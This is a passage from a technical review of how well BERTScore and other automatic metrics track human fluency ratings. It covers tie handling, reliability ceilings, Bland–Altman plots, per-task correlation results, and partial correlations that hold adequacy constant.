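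Pooling can also make a metric look worse. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) had an annotator pick the best and worst of three Spanish translations for each of 100 Esperanto sentences. COMET's Kendall correlation was 0.42 when they calculated it for each sentence and averaged the results, but only 0.18 in magnitude when they pooled the scores. (The pooled figure was negative, probably because the best translation was coded as rank 1.) The annotator only ranked translations of the same sentence, so the rankings could not reflect differences in COMET scores between sentences.

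Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping by input. They concede that this doesn't test whether a given score means the same quality for every input. A developer who wants to discard all outputs below a fixed BERTScore needs to know that. Grouping by input also leaves few scores in each group. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a trivial slip, that translation becomes an extreme outlier in its group.

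As a compromise, Dilanni and Deutsch propose computing the differences between translations of the same input, then pooling the differences from all inputs into one Pearson correlation. For A, B and C in the example, this correlation is −1. On English–German data from 2024, it was 0.241 for BERTScore and 0.223 for the candidate-only metric. Under ordinary pooling, the candidate-only metric scored higher, with 0.306 to BERTScore's 0.201.

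Dilanni and Deutsch count this reversal in favour of their statistic. They assume that a candidate-only metric mainly detects fluency and style problems, and so should rank low. That makes sense if the aim is to predict overall quality, but such a metric could still measure fluency well. A researcher with separate fluency ratings therefore has no reason to prefer a statistic because it ranks candidate-only metrics low.

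### Ties

Raters often give two translations of a sentence the same score, especially when both are free of errors. In the WMT test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, between 15% and 53% of pairs were tied. BERTScore almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score.

Suppose raters give four translations of one sentence 5, 5, 4 and 2, while the metric gives them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.70. Three pairs are in the right order (*S* = 3), two are reversed (*R* = 2), and one is tied only in the human scores ($T_h$ = 1). No pair is tied only in the metric's scores ($T_m$ = 0) or in both ($T_{hm}$ = 0). The usual version of Kendall's correlation for data with ties is

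$$\tau_b = \frac{S - R}{\sqrt{(S + R + T_h)(S + R + T_m)}}$$

which gives 1/√30, or 0.18. Pairs tied in both sets of scores do not appear in the formula, so a metric gets no credit for recognising that two translations are equally good. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argued that this is a weakness and that it is even possible to game some versions of the statistic. They proposed an accuracy that counts correct ties as successes:

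$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{S + T_{hm}}{S + R + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

On its own, this formula would put BERTScore at a disadvantage, because its scores rarely tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added "tie calibration", which treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. For each metric, they choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. In the example, accuracy is 3/6 without a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 correctly ties the first two translations and wrongly ties the second and third, and accuracy rises to 4/6.

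Perrella and colleagues object that choosing the threshold on the test data favours metrics with finely graded scores, for which small changes in the threshold can produce almost any number of ties. They added tiny random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4-based metric that gives whole penalty points. On a version of the data without human ties, the noisy copy would have ranked second and the original second to last, even though the noise contained no information about quality. They consider it better to choose the threshold on separate data, but this did not fully solve the problem because the rankings then depended on how common ties were in that data. Shayegh and colleagues regard the question as unsettled and compare only whole systems, whose average scores rarely tie.

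Because tie calibration can set a threshold high enough to tie every pair, a metric's accuracy can never be lower than the share of human ties. In the 2024 English–German data, the source-only metric, which ties all translations of a sentence, reached 0.429. BLEU reached 0.431 and BERTScore 0.435, so neither was much better than declaring every pair a tie. Ties can be much more common in fluency ratings. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, where fewer than one in ten translations had any fluency errors, at least 80% of pairs would be tied on fluency, so a program that gave every translation the same score would be at least 80% accurate.

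### The limit set by noisy ratings

Even a metric that measured fluency perfectly would not correlate perfectly with human ratings, because the ratings contain noise. Suppose each rating is the text's true fluency plus a random error, and different raters' errors are independent and have the same variance. The correlation between two raters then equals the reliability, which is the share of the variance in their ratings that comes from true fluency.

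If two raters correlate at 0.4, then 40% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from differences in true fluency and 60% is noise. A perfect metric has no noise, so its correlation with one rater is the square root of the correlation between the two raters, √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

Averaging several raters leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the noise by the number of raters. With three raters, the noise falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the reliability of their average is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of raters *k*:

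$$\text{rel}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{rel}_1}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{rel}_1} \qquad \text{rel}_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.4}{1 + 2 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

A perfect metric can therefore be expected to reach a correlation of at most √0.67 ≈ 0.82 with the average of three raters, or 0.93 with the average of ten.

Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling estimates the correlation with noise-free ratings. For a metric that correlates at 0.45 with a single rater, the estimate would be 0.71. If the 0.45 were instead with the average of three raters, the estimate would be 0.55. Two studies that report the same correlation may therefore have tested metrics of quite different quality.

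The ceiling is accurate only if its assumptions hold. If raters share a bias, such as marking down long sentences, the bias raises their agreement, and a metric with the same bias can correlate with their scores more strongly than a perfect measure of fluency could. Reliability also depends on the texts. When nearly all of them are fluent, their true fluency varies little, so the correlation between raters falls even if the raters are as careful as before. The formula also does not work with rates of exact agreement, like the 40% that Callison-Burch and colleagues reported for fluency scores, because these are not correlations.

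For the same reason, a metric can be closer to one noisy rater than another noisy rater is. In the example above, the second rater reaches 0.4 and a perfect metric 0.63. Dilanni and Deutsch treated two extra rounds of human annotation of the 2023 English–German data as if they were metrics. These rounds ranked first and second under their own statistic, but fifth and eighth under the tie-aware accuracy, behind several metrics. They count this against the tie-aware accuracy because they assume that people judge translations better than metrics do. Even if people do, noise in the ratings could still place the human rounds below some metrics.

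### Correlation is not interchangeability

A metric can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still give the wrong number for nearly every text. If it always scores half a point too high, the Pearson correlation is 1. It is also 1 if the metric compresses the scale, as in this invented example:

| Text | Human rating | Metric | Difference | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.50 |
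| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 4.50 |

These two faults matter if someone uses the metric's scores in place of human ratings, for example to decide whether a system has reached a fluency of 4, but not if they only use the scores to rank systems.

Human raters can also differ by a constant amount. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) corrects for possible differences in strictness between evaluators of different languages. All the evaluators score a shared set of 1,000 English translations. The correction for a language pair is the consensus score on that set minus the average score that pair's evaluators gave it. Adding this correction to all the pair's scores doesn't change any correlation within the pair, but it can change which language appears to have the better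 translations.

A Bland–Altman plot shows such faults. Each text is a point, with the mean of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. One horizontal line marks the average difference, and two more mark the "limits of agreement", 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between these limits. A metric that is always half a point too high produces a horizontal row of points at +0.5. The compressed metric in the table has an average difference of 0, but its points slope down from +1 to −1. Its limits of agreement are about ±1.55, which is too wide on a five-point scale for the metric to replace a rater.

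The plot only makes sense if both scores are in the same units. Subtracting a fluency rating of 4.5 from a BERTScore of 0.90 gives −3.6, which says nothing about the metric. The researcher first has to convert metric scores into predicted ratings, usually by fitting a straight line. For the four systems at the start, the line is

$$\text{predicted rating} = 11.3 \times \text{metric score} - 5.89$$

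It predicts 4.28, 4.39, 4.51 and 2.02 for A, B, C and D, all within about 0.2 points of the human averages. The metric therefore gives a fair estimate of each system's fluency, even though it ranks the top three in the wrong order.

That result makes the agreement look better than it is, because the line was fitted to the same four systems, which forces the average difference to be zero. A fair test would fit the line on one set of texts and draw the plot for another. When the correlation is weak, the predicted ratings also vary less than the human ones. At a correlation of 0.4, they have only 40% of the spread, so the plot should slope downward somewhat. Because human ratings are noisy, the limits of agreement would be fairly wide even for a perfect metric. The same plot for two human raters shows how wide the limits are between people.

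A metric can be useful without being interchangeable with raters. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) combine human ratings of a few texts with metric scores for many more, using the rated texts to correct the metric's bias. The metric and the raters can use different scales. The saving depends on how strongly the metric's score differences between two systems correlate, across texts, with the differences in human ratings. At a correlation of 0.6, the method needs about 36% fewer human ratings (0.6 squared) for the same precision, provided that there are many unrated texts. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric with a negative correlation can save work.

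## How closely have BERTScore and other metrics followed human fluency ratings?

The best-known evidence for BERTScore concerns overall quality. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore's F1 correlated with human scores at 0.999 when they compared average scores for the 16 German–English systems in the 2018 WMT competition. WMT's official scores contained no separate fluency rating by then, so this result is little evidence of how well BERTScore tracks fluency. In studies where people rated fluency or grammar separately, BERTScore's correlation with fluency ratings of single texts ranges from less than 0.1 to about 0.64, and it is nearly always lower than the correlation with adequacy.

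### Precision, recall and grammar

One of these tests is in an appendix to the BERTScore paper. Zhang and colleagues took an existing collection of shortened texts that people had rated for meaning (how well the short version preserves the original's meaning) and for grammar. They calculated these Pearson correlations:

| Metric | Meaning | Grammar | Average of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
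| BERTScore precision | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Precision correlates better than recall with grammar ratings but less well with meaning ratings, as the formulas would suggest. The word-overlap metrics barely correlate with grammar ratings. F1 correlates best with the average of the two ratings, so a researcher with only a combined rating would choose F1 and not see that precision does better on grammar.

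Precision's advantage on grammar mostly disappears in other data. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) tested many metrics on existing collections of human ratings, four of which include fluency. For texts that describe database entries, the Pearson correlation with fluency was 0.61 for precision and 0.65 for recall. Precision and recall were level on two sets of simplified sentences, at 0.57 on one and 0.21 on the other. Precision was ahead only on news summaries (0.16 to 0.14). The order also depends on the statistic, since Kendall's correlation put precision slightly ahead of recall on the database descriptions (0.50 to 0.48).

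The pattern recurs in a weaker form. On the database descriptions, recall was ahead of precision by 0.12 for correctness of content but by only 0.04 for fluency. On the summaries, it was 0.06 ahead for correctness and slightly behind for fluency. One of the simplification sets shows a similar but smaller difference, and the other does not. Precision therefore seems relatively more sensitive to wording than recall, but these results don't justify reporting it as a fluency score.

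### Results by task

The database descriptions predate BERTScore. Shimorina's *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) used 223 sets of facts and the texts that nine systems generated from them. Three crowd workers rated each text for adequacy, grammaticality and fluency on three-point scales. Across individual texts, METEOR's Spearman correlation with adequacy was 0.73. All other correlations between a metric and a human rating, including those with fluency, were between 0.49 and 0.59. Scialom and Hill found correlations with fluency of 0.60 for BERTScore and 0.54 for BLEU. Their data set has 2,007 texts, exactly 223 times nine, so they appear to have reused Shimorina's ratings, and the two studies should count as one set of human judgements.

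In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) separated fluency from adequacy more carefully. They evaluated five systems that turn graphs of a sentence's meaning back into English, using 100 graphs to produce 500 sentences. Two trained annotators rated each sentence. Annotators first judged fluency on a slider, seeing only the generated sentences, and then judged adequacy with the graph beside them. BERTScore had the highest correlations of the five metrics tested, at 0.47 with fluency and 0.60 with adequacy, followed by METEOR at 0.41 and 0.57. All five metrics correlated more strongly with adequacy than with fluency.

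The highest correlation with fluency ratings of single texts comes from a specialised task, translating classical Chinese into Japanese by the traditional kanbun method, which reorders the characters and adds Japanese endings. In *Kanbun-LM*, Wang, Shimizu and Kawahara (2023) asked three people fluent in both languages to rate the output of three models on five-point scales. BERTScore's Pearson correlation was 0.64 with fluency and 0.71 with relevance, their term for how completely and accurately the content is translated. BLEU's correlations were slightly lower, at 0.59 and 0.67. Their definition of fluency also included preserving the rhythm of classical Chinese, which most other studies would not count.

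Agreement is much weaker for summaries. In SummEval, 16 models each summarised 100 news articles, and experts rated the 1,600 summaries. In Scialom and Hill's reanalysis, BERTScore correlated with fluency ratings at 0.17 and BLEU at 0.14. The number of three-word sequences not found in the article, adjusted for length, had a stronger correlation of −0.27, even though this crude statistic ignores the reference. Experts tended to rate summaries that copied more of the article as more fluent, probably because journalists had written the copied sentences.

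*Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (Joseph, Kazanas and colleagues, 2023) reports the weakest correlations. Its annotators scored each simplified sentence from 0 (no fluency problems) to 2 (severe problems), so a good metric would correlate strongly and negatively with the ratings. BERTScore's correlations had the right sign but were very weak: −0.17 in English, −0.08 in Spanish, −0.09 in French and −0.07 in Farsi.

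Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025), in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, also generated text from meaning graphs, in English and Chinese. Native speakers rated 25 sentences from each system on four-point scales. The paper gives average scores for five systems in each language, but no correlations. The Pearson correlation between BERTScore and fluency, calculated here from these averages, is 0.91 in English and 0.15 in Chinese. The correlation with adequacy is above 0.97 in both languages.

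In the table below, a positive number means that higher metric scores go with better ratings, so the signs from the medical study are reversed. "Adequacy" includes ratings that the studies call meaning, correctness, relevance or factuality. A dash means the study gives no figure. Scialom and Hill's figures use all available references. The system-level figures are Pearson correlations calculated from the published averages.

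| Task and study | Texts rated | Raters | Coefficient | BERTScore and fluency | BERTScore and adequacy | BLEU and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Segment level** | | | | | | |
| Text compression, Zhang and colleagues | – | – | Pearson | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Database descriptions, Shimorina | 2,007 | Three crowd workers per text | Spearman | – | – | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Database descriptions, Scialom and Hill | 2,007 | As above | Pearson | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
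| Simplification (ASSET), Scialom and Hill | 162 | Crowd workers | Pearson | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Simplification in three languages (MUSS), Scialom and Hill | 150 | Volunteers | Pearson | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| News summaries (SummEval), Scialom and Hill | 1,600 | Experts | Pearson | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| English from meaning graphs, Manning and colleagues | 500 | Two trained annotators per text | Not stated | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
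| Classical Chinese to Kanbun, Wang and colleagues | – | Three bilingual speakers | Pearson | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Medical simplification, English, Joseph and colleagues | 100 per system | Linguistics students | Pearson | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| The same, Spanish | 100 per system | As above | Pearson | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The same, French | 100 per system | As above | Pearson | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
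| The same, Farsi | 100 per system | As above | Pearson | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| **System level (five systems each)** | | | | | | |
| English from meaning graphs, Manning and colleagues | 100 per system | Two trained annotators per text | Pearson | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| English from meaning graphs, Markle and colleagues | 25 per system | Native speakers | Pearson | 0.91 | >0.99 | 0.77 |
| Chinese from meaning graphs, Markle and colleagues | 25 per system | Native speakers | Pearson | 0.15 | 0.98 | −0.07 |

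BERTScore follows adequacy at least as closely as fluency in every row except the one for summaries. That exception depends on treating adequacy as factual correctness, with which BERTScore correlated at 0.13. Its correlation with relevance, meaning the choice of important content, was 0.34. BERTScore usually follows fluency better than BLEU does, but the margin ranges from large to zero. Other metrics sometimes follow it more closely than BERTScore does. BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings of translations, correlated with fluency at 0.65 on the ASSET simplifications and 0.32 on the MUSS ones.

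These correlations show how BERTScore performed on the output of systems older or smaller than current large language models. GPT-3 wrote some of the medical simplifications, and the systems that Markle and colleagues had people rate in 2025 were built on much smaller models such as BART and T5.

### Why the results differ so much

One reason is that some collections contain a much wider range of fluency than others. In the Kanbun study, average fluency ranged from 2.2 for the weakest model to 3.9 for the strongest. Manning and colleagues' systems averaged between 37 and 78 out of 100. The weakest, which relied on handwritten rules, produced "Thank you read" where others produced versions of "thank you for reading". GPT-3's Spanish simplifications, however, had an average fluency penalty of 0.00, so there were practically no differences in fluency for a metric to detect.

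A narrow range lowers the correlation even if the metric is just as good. Suppose a metric's score depends on fluency in a straight line, plus random noise of constant size, and that the correlation is *r*. If the standard deviation of fluency shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

If *r* = 0.6 and the spread is half the original (*u* = 0.5), the correlation falls to 0.35. Scialom and Hill make a related point, citing a study of sentence simplification, that it becomes harder for metrics to reflect human preferences as systems improve.

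The narrow range may also explain some of the gap between English and Chinese in Markle and colleagues' results. Average fluency ratings ran from 1.44 to 3.59 for the English systems, but only from 1.69 to 2.28 for the Chinese ones. The weakest English system often put technical labels from the graph, such as "full-affirmative", into its sentences. Without that system, the English correlation drops from 0.91 to 0.57. Still, the two Chinese systems with the highest BERTScores, both about 0.88, were rated 1.76 and 1.92 for fluency, while one with a BERTScore of 0.77 was rated 2.19. Five systems are too few to tell how much of this mismatch is due to chance.

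BERTScore can only be as good as its embeddings for the language being evaluated. Markle and colleagues generated text in English and four indigenous languages of the Americas. One of their models got a BERTScore of 0.80 in Navajo and 0.78 in Arápaho, but speakers of the two languages found its output nonsensical and ungrammatical. In English, a system with a BERTScore of 0.78 had an average fluency rating of 3.59 out of 4, the highest in the study. Markle and colleagues dropped the indigenous languages from their evaluation.

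Metrics can follow fluency ratings more closely when they have more **references**. BERTScore uses the best match when there are several, so a fluent candidate with unusual wording is more likely to resemble one of them. On the ASSET simplifications, BERTScore's correlation with fluency rose from 0.49 with one reference to 0.58 with all of them, and the correlation for precision alone rose from 0.39 to 0.57. On the database descriptions, BLEU gained more than BERTScore, rising from 0.44 to 0.54. Extra references don't always help, as BLEURT's correlation on the same descriptions fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

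The references in the medical study were sentences from plain-language summaries, which often added explanations and varied greatly in style. A fluent, faithful simplification could therefore look quite different from its reference. In English, GPT-3 had a much lower fluency penalty (0.25) than one version of mT5 (0.58), a smaller model that Joseph and colleagues had trained on this task, but its BERTScore was slightly lower (0.877 against 0.884). In Farsi, annotators rated the references themselves as less fluent than the output of any of the four systems, with an average penalty of 0.82 for the references and between 0.06 and 0.59 for the systems.

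**The level of analysis** can change the result greatly. In Manning and colleagues' data, BERTScore's correlation with human fluency ratings is 0.47 for single sentences and 0.94 for the averages of the same five systems. Most of the difference comes from averaging, and a little comes from the rule-based system, which is far behind the rest. Without that system, the correlation between the averages is 0.87.

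Shimorina's results seem to point the other way. Every correlation was statistically significant across single texts, but across the nine system averages only the correlation between METEOR and adequacy was. Much of this difference comes from sample size. With nine systems, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and Shimorina set a stricter threshold to allow for multiple comparisons. With about 2,000 texts, a correlation of 0.05 is enough. The significance results therefore don't show whether the metrics failed to follow fluency across systems or followed it closely across single texts.

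**Disagreement between raters** also limits the correlations. Manning and colleagues' annotators agreed less about fluency than about adequacy, with average Spearman correlations of 0.51 and 0.65 between the two people rating the same sentences. Fluency agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.83 across pairs of annotators. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two raters has a reliability of about 0.68 for fluency and 0.79 for adequacy, so a perfect metric would correlate with the averaged ratings at only about 0.82 for fluency and 0.89 for adequacy. Dividing by these ceilings raises BERTScore's correlation from 0.47 to 0.57 for fluency and from 0.60 to 0.68 for adequacy. The gap narrows from 0.13 to about 0.10, so noisier fluency ratings seem to explain only a small part of it. The correction is rough because it treats rank correlations as Pearson correlations and relies on an average over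 pairs whose agreement varied widely.

The collections also differ in how closely fluency and adequacy are related. Fluency and relevance have a Spearman correlation of 0.83 in the Kanbun ratings, compared with 0.58 for fluency and adequacy in Manning and colleagues' main study. The correlation was 0.68 in their pilot, which used older and mostly worse systems, and they suggest that the two qualities may be easier to separate when fewer sentences are very bad. BERTScore's correlation with fluency is also higher for Kanbun (0.64) than in Manning and colleagues' study (0.47), but a metric that responded only to meaning could produce the same difference.

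## Does BERTScore's correlation with fluency survive when adequacy is held constant?

If disfluent texts also tend to be inaccurate, a metric that responds only to meaning will seem to track fluency. Suppose such a metric correlates with adequacy ratings at 0.6, and adequacy ratings correlate with fluency ratings at 0.8. If the metric has no other link with fluency, it will correlate with fluency ratings at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Most of BERTScore's correlations with fluency ratings of single texts are below 0.48.

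In *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification*, Scialom, Martin and colleagues (2021) looked for spurious correlations in ratings of simplified sentences. They started with 100 simplifications written by automatic systems, each with 30 crowd ratings for fluency, 30 for meaning preservation and 30 for simplicity. BERTScore correlated with average fluency at 0.54, with meaning at 0.63 and with simplicity at 0.42. The correlation with simplicity was suspicious because nothing in BERTScore's formula rewards simple words. QuestEval, a metric that compares the facts in two texts by generating and answering questions about them, correlated with fluency at 0.46, although it does not assess wording. The fluency and meaning ratings correlated with each other at 0.80, more strongly than any metric did with either.

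Scialom and colleagues then collected 9,000 ratings of 100 simplifications written by people. They reasoned that nearly all of these would be fluent, so bad grammar would no longer lower the other ratings. On these texts, BERTScore's correlation was 0.14 with fluency and 0.19 with meaning, and neither was statistically significant. They concluded that much of the agreement on system-written texts had been spurious.

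### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is another way to hold meaning constant, and it requires no new texts. It uses one straight line to predict each text's BERTScore from its meaning rating and another to predict its fluency rating from its meaning rating, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. The result shows whether texts that are more fluent than their meaning ratings predict also tend to get higher BERTScores than those ratings predict. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) uses the same technique on summaries to control for differences between systems and datasets when comparing metrics with human judgements.

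With *B* for BERTScore, *F* for fluency and *M* for meaning, the formula is

$$r_{BF \cdot M} = \frac{r_{BF} - r_{BM}\, r_{FM}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{BM}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{FM}^2}}$$

The numerator is the observed correlation with fluency minus the correlation that a metric would get through meaning alone. Scialom and colleagues did not publish partial correlations, but their table contains the three numbers that the formula needs. For the system-written texts,

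$$r_{BF \cdot M} = \frac{0.536 - 0.633 \times 0.795}{\sqrt{1 - 0.633^2}\,\sqrt{1 - 0.795^2}} = \frac{0.033}{0.470} \approx 0.07$$

Across the 100 texts, BERTScore's correlation with fluency was 0.54, but a correlation of 0.50 would be expected just because both correlate with meaning. When meaning is held constant, the approximate 95% interval for BERTScore's correlation with fluency is −0.13 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no separate link or a modest one, but not a strong one. When fluency is held constant instead, BERTScore's correlation with meaning is still about 0.40, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.56.

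BLEU gives a similar result on the same texts, where its partial correlation with fluency is 0.09. In the ratings published with *Sentence Simplification with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018), BLEU correlated with fluency at 0.63. But it correlated with adequacy at 0.90, and the fluency and adequacy ratings correlated with each other at 0.69, so BLEU's partial correlation with fluency is only 0.03.

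### What the adjustment can remove

Holding adequacy constant can also remove a real effect of fluency. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, a paper on a similar problem in psychology, warns that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias. Denkowski and Lavie pointed out that badly broken grammar lowers adequacy ratings too. If BERTScore also drops for such a sentence, controlling for adequacy removes much of that drop from the correlation, even though grammar caused it.

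This could have lowered the figure of 0.07, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If fluency and meaning ratings correlate at 0.8, a metric that responds only to fluency and correlates with it at 0.5 will correlate with meaning at 0.4. Its partial correlation with fluency, with meaning held constant, is then 0.33, well above 0.07. Such a metric would also correlate more strongly with fluency than with meaning, whereas BERTScore did the reverse.

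The 0.07 therefore means that BERTScore contained little information about fluency beyond what was already in the meaning ratings. BERTScore may still respond to grammatical errors, but testing that directly requires texts built to vary one quality at a time.

### The narrow range of human-written texts

The drop to 0.14 on human-written texts is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these texts were probably fluent, and Scialom and colleagues found that raters agreed less about them. A narrow range of fluency and inconsistent ratings both lower the correlation, even for a good measure.

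Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021), in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*, show that a narrow range of quality can weaken a metric's correlation with human ratings, although they measured this for simplicity rather than fluency. They collected 15 simplicity ratings for each of 600 simplifications by six systems. BERTScore precision correlated with simplicity at 0.62 across all 600. When they split the texts at the midpoint, the correlation was 0.51 in the lower-rated half and 0.29 in the higher-rated half. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) points out that if all the texts have identical quality, the Pearson correlation is zero or undefined however good the metric is.

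Large language models have made this problem common. In *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (2024), simplifications by GPT-4 and a smaller T5 model averaged between 2.98 and 3.00 for fluency on a three-point scale, and between 1.16 and 2.90 for meaning. A metric could still track meaning in those data, but fluency barely varied. In *DETECT* (2025), Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues had three experts rate German simplifications by six language models, and more than half of the texts got the maximum score for fluency. Agreement between the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.38 for fluency and 0.78 for meaning.

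By the formula for a reduced spread in the previous section, a narrow range alone could explain the drop from 0.54 to 0.14 only if the standard deviation of fluency in the human-written texts were about 22% of that in the system-written texts. Scialom and colleagues don't report the standard deviations. But the fluency ratings of the human-written texts still correlated with simplicity ratings at 0.74, so they were not mostly random noise.

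### Attempts to reproduce the result

Later work casts doubt on the 0.14. Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2023), in *Simplicity Level Estimate (SLE)*, recalculated correlations with simplicity on the same human-written texts and got much higher values for metrics that use references, including 0.39 for BERTScore, compared with 0.09 in the original paper. They contacted Scialom and colleagues, who no longer had code that could reproduce the original figures.

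In *REFeREE*, Huang and Kochmar (2024) recalculated the correlations with fluency too. On the human-written texts, BERTScore F1 correlated with fluency at 0.21 and BERTScore precision at 0.43. Scialom and colleagues didn't state which version they used. It may have been F1, because their correlations with fluency and simplicity are closer to Huang and Kochmar's figures for F1 than to those for precision, though their correlation with meaning doesn't clearly favour either version. The choice of version would not explain all the differences between the three papers, because their correlations for BLEU and other metrics also differ. Huang and Kochmar's figures are also rough, since they are averages over five test sets of only about 20 texts each.

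*LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022) tested BERTScore precision on most of Alva-Manchego and colleagues' texts and on 500 simplified news sentences from five systems. The last column of this table gives partial correlations calculated from the published figures.

| Texts | BERTScore version | With fluency | With meaning | With fluency, meaning held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-written, Scialom and colleagues | Not stated | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
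| Human-written, Scialom and colleagues | Not stated | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Human-written, Huang and Kochmar | F1 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Human-written, Huang and Kochmar | Precision | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Six systems, Huang and Kochmar | F1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.01 (assumes 0.8) |
| Six systems, Huang and Kochmar | Precision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.14 (assumes 0.8) |
| Six systems, Maddela and colleagues | Precision | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.21 (assumes 0.8) |
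| News sentences, Maddela and colleagues | Precision | 0.38 | 0.27 | At least 0.28 |

The calculation uses Scialom and colleagues' correlation of 0.53 between fluency and meaning ratings for the human-written texts. For the six systems, it assumes a correlation of 0.8, as in the other system-written collection. If the true correlation were 0.7, Huang and Kochmar's partial correlations would rise to 0.11 for F1 and 0.20 for precision. At 0.9, they would fall to −0.14 and 0.05.

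The news sentences need no such assumption. When a metric correlates more strongly with fluency than with meaning, and both correlations are positive, the partial correlation cannot be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{BF}^2 - r_{BM}^2}{1 - r_{BM}^2}}$$

This gives 0.28 for the news sentences and 0.35 for precision on the human-written texts. Since 0.35 is close to 0.36, combining numbers from two papers makes little difference to the latter figure.

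In these data, F1, the version researchers usually report, therefore has little or no correlation with fluency once adequacy is held constant. Precision still seems to correlate with fluency, although the strength of the correlation varies considerably.

### Does precision really measure fluency?

Precision might also keep its correlation with fluency because it hardly penalises omissions. One system in Alva-Manchego and colleagues' data shortened "In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State and was victorious" to "In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State." The result is fluent but leaves out the victory, and its precision was 0.984. A garbled sentence with the same meaning rating will probably have lower precision and lower fluency, so precision will correlate with fluency among texts with equal meaning ratings. That could happen even if precision responded only to wrong content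 and not to grammar. Omissions may be especially common in simplified news. When T5 simplified news sentences in *An In-depth Evaluation*, it often deleted long passages, and its output averaged 2.99 out of 3 for fluency but only 1.16 for meaning.

Noise in the meaning ratings could also explain the leftover correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for a noisy measure of something removes only part of its influence. Large samples make this worse because they make the leftover correlation statistically significant.

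Controlling for noisy adequacy ratings can leave a substantial correlation between a metric and fluency, even if the metric responds only to adequacy. Suppose such a metric correlates with true adequacy at 0.7, and true adequacy correlates with fluency at 0.8. If the fluency ratings are free of noise but the adequacy ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the partial correlation between the metric and fluency is 0.34. With perfectly reliable adequacy ratings, it would be 0.

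However, noise alone probably doesn't explain the result for the news sentences. A metric that responded only to meaning could correlate at 0.38 with fluency and 0.27 with meaning only if the meaning ratings were at most about half as reliable as the fluency ratings. Raters usually agree more about meaning than about fluency, as they did in the German data and in Manning and colleagues' study of text generated from meaning graphs. The omission problem is harder to rule out, because it would arise even with perfect ratings.

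### Translations of the same sentence

All these calculations pool texts with different inputs. Fluency and adequacy can be related quite differently among translations of one sentence. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) calculated separate fluency and accuracy scores from MQM error labels on WMT translations. The two scores correlated at 0.39 across the whole collection but negatively within most source segments.

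Lim and colleagues give the example of the English sentence "I issued you a refund of the book." A German translation with "gab" ("gave") scored 25 out of 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy. A translation with "stellte ... aus", a more exact rendering of "issued", scored 25 for accuracy but 23 for fluency, because that past tense is typical of formal writing. They suggest that such trade-offs arise when the available translations are all good, so that one can be more fluent than another only by being less accurate. Whole systems can also differ this way, with one more fluent and another more accurate.

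*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) reports a slight trade-off between fluency and faithfulness across literary paragraphs, with a partial correlation of −0.08 after controlling for paragraph length. The relationship was more clearly negative for human translations than for machine translations, where it was sometimes positive. This evidence is weaker because automatic metrics scored both qualities.

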